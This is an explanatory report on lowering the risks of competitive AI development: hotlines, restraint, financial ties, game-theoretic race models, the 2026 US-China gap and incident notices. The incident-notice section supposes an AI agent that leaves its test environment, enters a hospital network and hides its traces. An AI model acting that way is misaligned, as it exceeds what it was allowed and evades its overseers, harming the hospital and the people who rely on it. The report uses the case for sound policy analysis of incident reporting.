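# Confidence-building, restraint and financial ties as ways to lower the risks of competitive AI development

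## The three tools and the risks they are meant to lower

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain by being first and can move faster by spending less on safety. The leading companies build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and governments back these companies for economic and military reasons. Three kinds of tools aim to make such a race less dangerous without ending the rivalry behind it.

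A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as a hotline, a notice or a data exchange, that lowers the chance that rivals will misread each other without limiting what they may own or build. The best-known example is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963.

Restraint means choosing to develop or use a capability more slowly, less widely or not at all, either alone or by agreement with others. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union apparently held back on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons through tacit understanding, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

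The remaining tool is financial ties, which can be either built or cut. Financial coupling means creating or keeping investments and shared ownership that give one party a stake in another's fortunes. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed a strong form of coupling: a joint US–Chinese AI laboratory with a chief executive from each country, equal control, and taxes that give each government an equal share of the profits. Financial decoupling means cutting or limiting such ties through investment bans, exposure limits or separate markets. For example, US Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 bar Americans from some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and require them to notify the Treasury of others.

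### Confidence-building and arms control

CNAS defines arms control as agreements to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or employing certain weapons. These agreements limit what states do, whereas CBMs make it easier for others to understand what states are doing. For example, a navy that announces a missile test in advance keeps the missile, but its neighbours know that the launch is a test. The scholar Marie-France Desjardins sorts CBMs into four groups: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting readiness and operations. Limits on readiness come close to arms control, since an army that agrees to keep its tanks away from a border gives up some freedom to deploy them. But it still owns the tanks, and much of the limit's value is that moving them would warn the other side.

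Confidence-building grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both superpowers accepted that war might come, but they wanted to be sure that it would start only by deliberate decision. In June 1963, less than a year after the crisis, they signed a memorandum to set up a direct line between their leaders. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies and set up regular consultations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 made confidence-building a formal category of European diplomacy and asked its signatories to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The later record outside Europe is mixed. Border agreements between China and India did not prevent the clashes of 2020, though CNAS credits them with a lower death toll, because both armies mostly kept their promise not to use firearms.

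### What could go wrong, and where each tool acts

The risk closest to everyday engineering is inadequate safety work. A military that expects its rival to field a new AI system soon has a reason to cut testing short, and a rival that sees this has the same reason. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety and supports the claim mostly by analogy: competition may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War, and the rush to market appears to have worsened accident risks in self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggests that even the perception of an arms race could discourage precautions and make international coordination harder. The position paper offers a plausible mechanism but does not measure its effect.

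CBMs most directly address the danger of unintended escalation. Suppose an autonomous vessel fires on a patrol boat in disputed waters. The other government cannot tell whether a commander ordered the shot, and the vessel's owner may be unable to call it back if the communication link has failed. CNAS also argued in 2021 that machines could not follow the loose guidance that human officers receive, such as an instruction to defend a claim without starting a war. Language models have since become much better at interpreting such instructions, which weakens that point, but the other government still has to guess at intent.

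AI incidents can also cross borders through commerce. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). A hidden flaw in a Chinese model could therefore surface at an American company, and neither government would at first know whether it was a defect or an attack.

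Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one firm or market to others. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap rival to the best American models, the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The price fell because investors changed their minds about what chips would be worth, not because an AI system had failed. Full contagion also requires debts or shared holdings that pass the loss on to others.

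These dangers can follow from one another:

Fear of falling behind → less testing → an AI failure → a rival mistakes it for an attack → retaliation → losses spread through markets

Financial coupling is supposed to ease the fear of falling behind, because a party that shares in its rival's gains loses less by coming second. Restraint leaves time for testing and can keep a doubtful system out of use. Confidence-building measures reduce the chance that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. An incident channel would extend the idea of the hotline to AI by giving governments an agreed line for telling each other about serious AI failures or attacks. Decoupling is supposed to stop losses in one country from reaching another, but it does so by removing the ties that coupling relies on, so it is impossible to pursue both fully.

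### When reassurance is enough

Whether a hotline or a notice can change behaviour depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. Game theory analyses such decisions using the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, illustrate it with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the one who swerves first loses. If one swerves and the other drives on, neither could have done better by switching, because the driver who swerved would have died and the other would have given up a win.

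Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model fully or rush it out. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag hunt:

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. In the table, A earns 4 instead of 3 by rushing when B tests, and 1 instead of 0 by rushing when B rushes. Rushing is therefore always better for A, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to rush and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both tested.

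The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both developers test and one in which both rush. Its table differs from that of the prisoner's dilemma only in what a developer gets for rushing past a careful rival, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt.

Whether reassurance can change A's choice depends on that one number. Let p be the probability A assigns to B testing. In the stag hunt, testing gives A an expected payoff of 3p and rushing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A should test whenever p is above one half. A CBM that raises A's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore moves A from rushing to testing. In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing gives 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than the 3p from testing, so A does better by rushing even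 if it is certain that B will test.

Solving a prisoner's dilemma therefore requires changing the payoffs, either directly or through enforcement. In this example, a penalty worth more than 1 for rushing would make testing the better choice for both developers. A large enough financial stake would do the same. If each developer swaps a share s of its own payoff for the same share of its rival's, A earns 4(1 − s) by rushing while B tests and 3 by testing too, so testing is better once s exceeds one quarter. The threshold is the same when B rushes. An equal split like the one Goldstein and Salib propose would be well above it, but would work only for gains that shares can transfer, such as profits, and not for a military advantage. Penalties require someone to detect the rushing first, and inspections and data exchanges can help with that even when reassurance alone would fail.

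### Is "arms race" the right name?

Babic and Wong argue that AI competition resembles a stag hunt and that "AI race" is a misnomer. They say a race has a prize that only one side can enjoy. Many people can use the same AI model at once, and DeepSeek gives its models away for anyone to run. They argue that both sides can gain together from trade and from avoiding shared mistakes, such as a reckless deployment in a conflict.

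CNAS reached a similar view of military AI. It described AI as a general-purpose technology like the computer or the internal combustion engine, and said that military spending on it was modest in 2021 and that armed forces were adopting it much as they had adopted earlier information technology. Commercial behaviour since then often fits this description. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Governments in an arms race do not usually allow the sale of important components to each other, but in December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China for a 25 per cent fee.

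There are also many reasons to see AI development as a race. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious campaigns to extract capabilities from US models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Although many people can share a model, the payoff table that applies depends on whether a developer gains more by rushing past a careful rival than it would if both were careful. A company that captures a market, or a state that gains a temporary edge in cyberattack, may well gain more by rushing. "Arms race" is a poor name for an industry that mostly sells software to businesses, but commercial rivals are also tempted to skimp on testing.

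### The US–China gap at the end of 2026

How close the competitors are also affects what they should do. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should run, but two runners on the same starting line should agree to call off the race, because each has a serious chance of losing. They add that if a growing lead brings growing rewards, extra effort gains the least when the sides are level. The argument depends on a truce that both sides can trust, and they concede that each would suspect the other of racing in secret, so they call for inspections like those under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty.

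American companies were ahead in late 2026. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) index of general capability, published on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. About a month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 65 for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the same Kimi model. The other main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to that lag because American companies often keep their best models in-house before release. Tom's Hardware also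 estimates a lag of up to nine months, noting that Washington has tightened access to rented chips and American developers have made it harder to train rival models on their outputs.

Some estimates look much smaller. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent on the LiveBench test, and Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index described it as "effectively closed" at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. But a percentage gap on one test and a lag in months measure different things, and when the leading models score close together, a few points can represent half a year of work. The gap also depends on the test. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American government assessment of cyberattack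 skills in July, against an average of 76.2 for the top US models. The lag in months is more useful for deciding whether to slow down, because it is roughly how long the leader could pause before a follower caught up, if the follower kept its pace.

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown, but neither the US nor the Chinese government seems willing, El Financiero reports. The US lead of seven to nine months is neither a tie nor a very large lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, recalls hearing repeatedly in Washington that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down if it were further ahead. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

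## How competition lowers safety, and what reduces the effect

In the two payoff tables above, a developer either tests its AI model fully or rushes it out. Real developers choose how much safety work to do, often without knowing how strong their rivals are. Race models include both this choice and this uncertainty. They all show that competition can push safety below the level that every competitor would prefer, but their results differ on whether more information, or fewer competitors, makes a race safer.

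### The basic race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

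A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that rarely changes who wins, but if μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping its precautions while the strongest team keeps its own.

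Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the gain is εes/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The cost is ε/n.

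In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/μ = 1/n. This gives

s = μ/(en), when μ is below en.

When μ is en or more, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team chooses s = 1. Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would achieve it. Public test scores now rank the leading models, so the case is mainly useful as a baseline.

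With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team can choose more safety because it will probably win anyway. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses safety x/b, up to a maximum of 1. Here b = e(n − 1) + 1, where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. With two teams and full enmity (e = 1), b is 2, so a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.4.

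With public information, every team knows every capability, and the strongest team always wins. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up (1 − e)s. The runner-up stays back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose s no higher than Δ/e, which leaves little room for caution when its lead is narrow.

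Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster:

| What each team knows | Range of μ | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ < en | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Nothing | μ ≥ en | 0 |
| Its own capability | μ < b | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)b) |
| Its own capability | μ ≥ b | bⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every capability | μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |
| Every capability | μ ≥ e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

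### What the numbers imply for transparency and trust

For two teams, the formulas give these disaster risks:

| μ | Enmity e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues call such knowledge an information hazard, which is true information whose spread raises expected harm. A team that learns it is behind has a reason to take more risks, and two teams that learn they are evenly matched have a reason to cut safety to get ahead of each other.

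Teams cannot unlearn their own capabilities, so the practical choice is usually between keeping that information private and disclosing it. When μ is 1, disclosure does not change the risk between bitter enemies, but cuts it from 56 to 42 per cent when enmity is 0.5. When μ is 2, disclosure raises the risk at both levels of enmity. In this model, disclosure therefore lowers the risk only if enmity is low and cutting corners can make a large difference to who wins.

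Lower enmity reduces the risk, or leaves it at zero, in every column. When μ is 1 and capabilities are public, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, but concede that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Hiding capabilities could therefore raise enmity while it removes the information hazard. Cross-holdings, in which rivals own shares in each other, are another way to lower enmity.

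In the model, the only hazardous information is how capable each team is. Advance notices and incident reports need not reveal who is ahead, so the model is no reason to avoid them.

### When the leader can still lose

In the basic model the highest score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, replaced this certainty with a probability. In their two-state version, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

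1/(1 + exp(−md)).

Here m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as the 2013 model.

This changes the result on transparency. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, public information makes the race safer, even though the two states are nearly bitter enemies.

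This is because danger arises differently in the two cases. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which each side cuts safety to get slightly ahead. If a slight lead barely improves the odds, cutting safety stops being worthwhile and both sides quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they think they are behind, and these states become more careful only slowly as m falls. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

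Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, but can be harmful near the end. They admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, but expect it to be high when a new technology is a further step along a known path and low when developers are still exploring many approaches. Training ever larger language models looks like a known path, but Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up with American models within months, which suggests that a small lead is not very decisive. A government that expects the next advance to be decisive will still behave as if it were. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can itself raise the risk.

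Cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik 1, also in 1957, revealed Soviet progress but sped up competition. It proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, pushed forward a delayed satellite programme. The first American satellite followed four months after Sputnik.

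These cases show how fast states built, but not how much safety they gave up. The Manhattan Project is closer to the model. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some still worried until the first test in 1945. The United States pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

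### Trading knowledge for restraint

Besides disclosing its capabilities to show a rival how far behind it is, a leader can share the knowledge itself, which can give the rival a reason to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analysed a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons and received access to civilian nuclear technology.

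When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning is worth 10, racing lowers each side's payoff by 1, and the shared knowledge raises the laggard's payoff by 2 and lowers the leader's by 2. Let q be the laggard's chance of winning a race.

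- The laggard expects 10q − 1 from racing and 2 from the pact, so it accepts if q is below 30 per cent.
- The leader expects 10(1 − q) − 1 from racing and 10 − 2 from the pact, so it accepts if q is above 10 per cent.

Both sides prefer the pact only when the laggard's chance of winning is neither too high nor too low. At 40 per cent, the laggard would rather race, while at 5 per cent the leader sees no need to give anything away.

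A leader could also pay a laggard to stop its research, but the laggard would then fall further behind each year. Once it could no longer threaten to catch up, the leader would have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. Stafford and Trager also found that the knowledge-sharing pact can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

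It is unclear whether the American lead of seven to nine months falls within the workable range, because that depends on the laggard's chance of overtaking, which a lag in months does not directly measure. A pact on AI would also need to separate the knowledge that the leader shares from the technology that the laggard gives up. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium in the nuclear case, but a general-purpose technology like AI has no such obvious line, since a method that improves a medical model may also improve a military one.

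### How many competitors there are

The number of rivals also affects safety. In the basic model with μ and e both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the disaster risk from 50 to 80 per cent without information and from 67 to 83 per cent with public information. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

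*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how competition affects safety when companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of it goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

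Their model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Above it, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI is equally likely to go well or badly, and that its builder gains 10 if it goes well but every company loses 20 if it goes badly. Building it is worth −5 on average. But if a rival is about to build it, letting the rival do so is worth −10, so the company still wants to build it first. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology, and why they ask for rules that would bind everyone.

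Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer companies than the critical number and raises it when there are more. With few companies, extra resources can go to safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in having fewer competitors with more support for each, and in a cautious public project that would encourage private companies to slow down.

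Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitively Irresponsible*. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, additional ones make everyone less reckless, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. Polborn is also an author of the 2026 paper, so the difference comes from the models' assumptions. The argument that merging AI companies would improve safety depends on which assumptions fit the industry.

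### How much faster a race goes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the effect of competition. In the model, three companies divide their compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three, and reaching advanced AI earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent.

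Two forces explain the gap in risk in Gan's model. Companies compete for the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the forces. That share falls to 44 per cent if racing at full speed carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent.

These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The large role of the contest therefore partly reflects an assumption about how hard companies race. The common rule is also far stricter than the word "slowdown" suggests. By the paper's formula for arrival times, a 69-month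 wait means putting less than 0.1 per cent of compute into capability research.

In the model, if one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. In the Chicago model, rivals also slow in response to a credible commitment, but Gan notes that their response depends on how the prize works and need not reinforce restraint. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so the incentive to race would fall and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Publishing only test scores would reveal a lead without removing it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

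### Is there a single prize?

In most of these models, one winner gets a large prize. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. The commercial market so far supports that doubt, since companies whose AI systems trail the leaders still find customers. If second place is worth having, enmity in the model is lower, and so is the risk.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number representing the strength of the rivalry. Under this definition, a country that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a disaster that harms both countries, so the conclusion that both will race follows almost directly from the definition.

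A market with several survivors also has more companies that can cause a disaster. The basic model assumes that only the winner can, but real companies that come second still train and release powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting the loser's safety count as well. With μ and e at 1, no information and a fully decisive race, their formula gives a disaster risk of 50 per cent if only the winner's safety matters and 75 per cent if both sides' safety counts equally. When both count, each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. Dropping the single prize can therefore lower the risk by reducing enmity, but also raise it by adding sources of failure.

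### Does safety always cost speed?

In the score c − s, each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. Chips do create such a trade-off, because a company cannot use the same processor for safety experiments and capability training at the same time. But the amount of performance lost per unit of safety is not fixed. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and what a company learns about safety today can protect its later models. Gan's model includes this kind of learning, which continues at half its normal pace without dedicated compute.

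*Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same speed, which neither can change. It lists this as a limitation, since a country could invest more to learn faster.

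A weaker trade-off between safety and speed does not remove the incentive to hurry. In Gan's scenario, requiring every company to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, five times the baseline, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, while coordinating on speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The voluntary White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 does not slow the race in this model, because it provides for safety audits but leaves each company free to set its own pace.

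### What changes when rivals can respond

The basic model has only one round, so developers can't react to each other, but real developers watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, including pausing and restarting. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

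Both companies do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is, is at least (1 − g) times the rate at which profits grow when both race. For example, if profits would grow by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the threshold is a hazard of 5 per cent a year. Whether the companies will actually hold back is a separate matter, because each might gain by speeding up alone. The result depends on the level of danger:

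- At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Each company will hold back if it expects the other to, so reassurance can lead both to hold back. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when that research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

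Transparency encourages a sprint in a single round by showing that a rival is close, but over many rounds it lets each side see that the other is keeping its word. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. American companies already delay disclosure in this way, often holding back their best models for two months.

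Experiments give some evidence on how people behave in repeated races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which players choose in each round between a safe move, which costs money and gains one step, and an unsafe move, which gains one and a half steps but raises the risk of a setback. The players do not know when the game will end, and whoever is ahead at that point wins the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a race of this kind pushed people towards unsafe choices, which fits the prediction that players who are behind take more risks. Frontier language models followed more extreme strategies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human decision-makers. A setback in the game hurts only the player in the lead, so the game cannot show how people would treat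 a disaster that harms everyone.

### What real developers do

Direct evidence on AI companies is much weaker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, asserts that companies often cut short planned safety evaluations when a competitor announces a breakthrough. This general claim matches what the models predict, but it isn't a measurement. A proper test would compare the planned and actual length of companies' evaluations of each AI model, before and after a rival's release.

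Companies' public support for slowing AI development fits more than one model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. The companies may be caught in a race that none of them wants, as the Chicago model suggests, or, as established companies, they may hope that regulation will keep out new competitors, as critics of the proposal suspect. One could tell these explanations apart by checking whether a company slows down when it can see its rivals slowing too.

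## Hotlines and incident notices

An incident notice has to convince a rival that an accident was not an attack, though it need not reveal who is ahead in a race. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche on this problem, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026. If AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

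### How a notice travels

Suppose an American company is testing an agent, and the agent leaves its test environment and enters the network of a Chinese hospital. Seven steps have to work before the two governments agree on what happened:

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company or the hospital notices the intrusion | The agent hides its traces, or each victim sees only part of the event |
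| Domestic reporting | The company tells its own government | No law requires a report, or the company waits until it is sure |
| Threshold | Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on | The two governments have not agreed what counts as an incident |
| Contact | A named office sends the notice to a named office abroad | Nobody is on duty, or the person on duty has no authority to act |
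| Authentication | The recipient confirms who sent the notice | Someone forges or alters it |
| Reply | The recipient acknowledges the notice and asks questions | Leaders forbid a reply for political reasons |
| Follow-up | Both sides exchange findings until the cause is clear | Secrecy or blame ends the exchange |

Small weaknesses add up along such a chain. If each of the seven steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 48 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would work 93 per cent of the time. Drills are a cheap way to find the weak steps before a crisis.

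Domestic reporting may be the hardest step to get right, because a government depends on the company to tell it what happened. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing deadlines differ widely. California's 2025 frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. China's 2025 cybersecurity rules give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious incidents and most other operators four hours. If the US waited for a report filed at California's 15-day deadline before notifying Beijing, Chinese officials could already have been investigating for two weeks.

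Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Moscow made no public announcement until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. Its duty to notify depends on radioactive material crossing a border, which instruments can measure. An AI incident has no equivalent of a radiation reading, so officials have to judge how serious it is.

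Experts disagree about how serious an incident must be to require a notice. Triolo expects a notice to be due when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The two governments could combine these proposals. Technical staff could exchange written notices about minor intrusions, which would give them practice, and telephone only when lives or essential services were at risk. Having two thresholds would keep the line from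 sitting idle for years between serious incidents and make serious notices less likely to be overlooked among trivial ones.

Secrecy is another obstacle, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A full account of how an agent broke into a hospital would also show others how to do it. The first notice needs to give only the time of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used, whether the company has stopped the agent, and whom to call. The description of the security flaw can wait until the hospital has fixed it, and the model's design never needs to be shared.

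### Why a rival should believe a notice

An attacker could also send a notice, calling its attack an accident to delay the response. The more often attackers would do this, the less informative a notice is.

Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a government network and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would send a notice after nine out of ten accidents and a false notice with one attack in ten, then 100 accidents would produce 90 notices and 100 attacks would produce 10. A notice would therefore lower Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. If Washington sent notices as often for attacks as for accidents, the estimate would stay at 50 per cent.

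Details that the recipient can check make lying harder. If the notice lists the agent's network addresses and the minute the company shut it down, Chinese technicians can compare these with their own logs. To pass this check, an attacker would have to give true addresses, which would help its victim find the intrusion, and actually stop at the stated time, which would end the attack.

The same numbers show that having a channel can also be dangerous. When no notice arrives, the probability of an attack rises from 50 to 90 per cent, because an honest government would usually have reported an accident. Without a channel, Beijing could infer nothing from silence. One side can therefore mistake an ordinary accident for an attack if it relies on a line that the other has failed to staff.

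### The Washington–Moscow hotline

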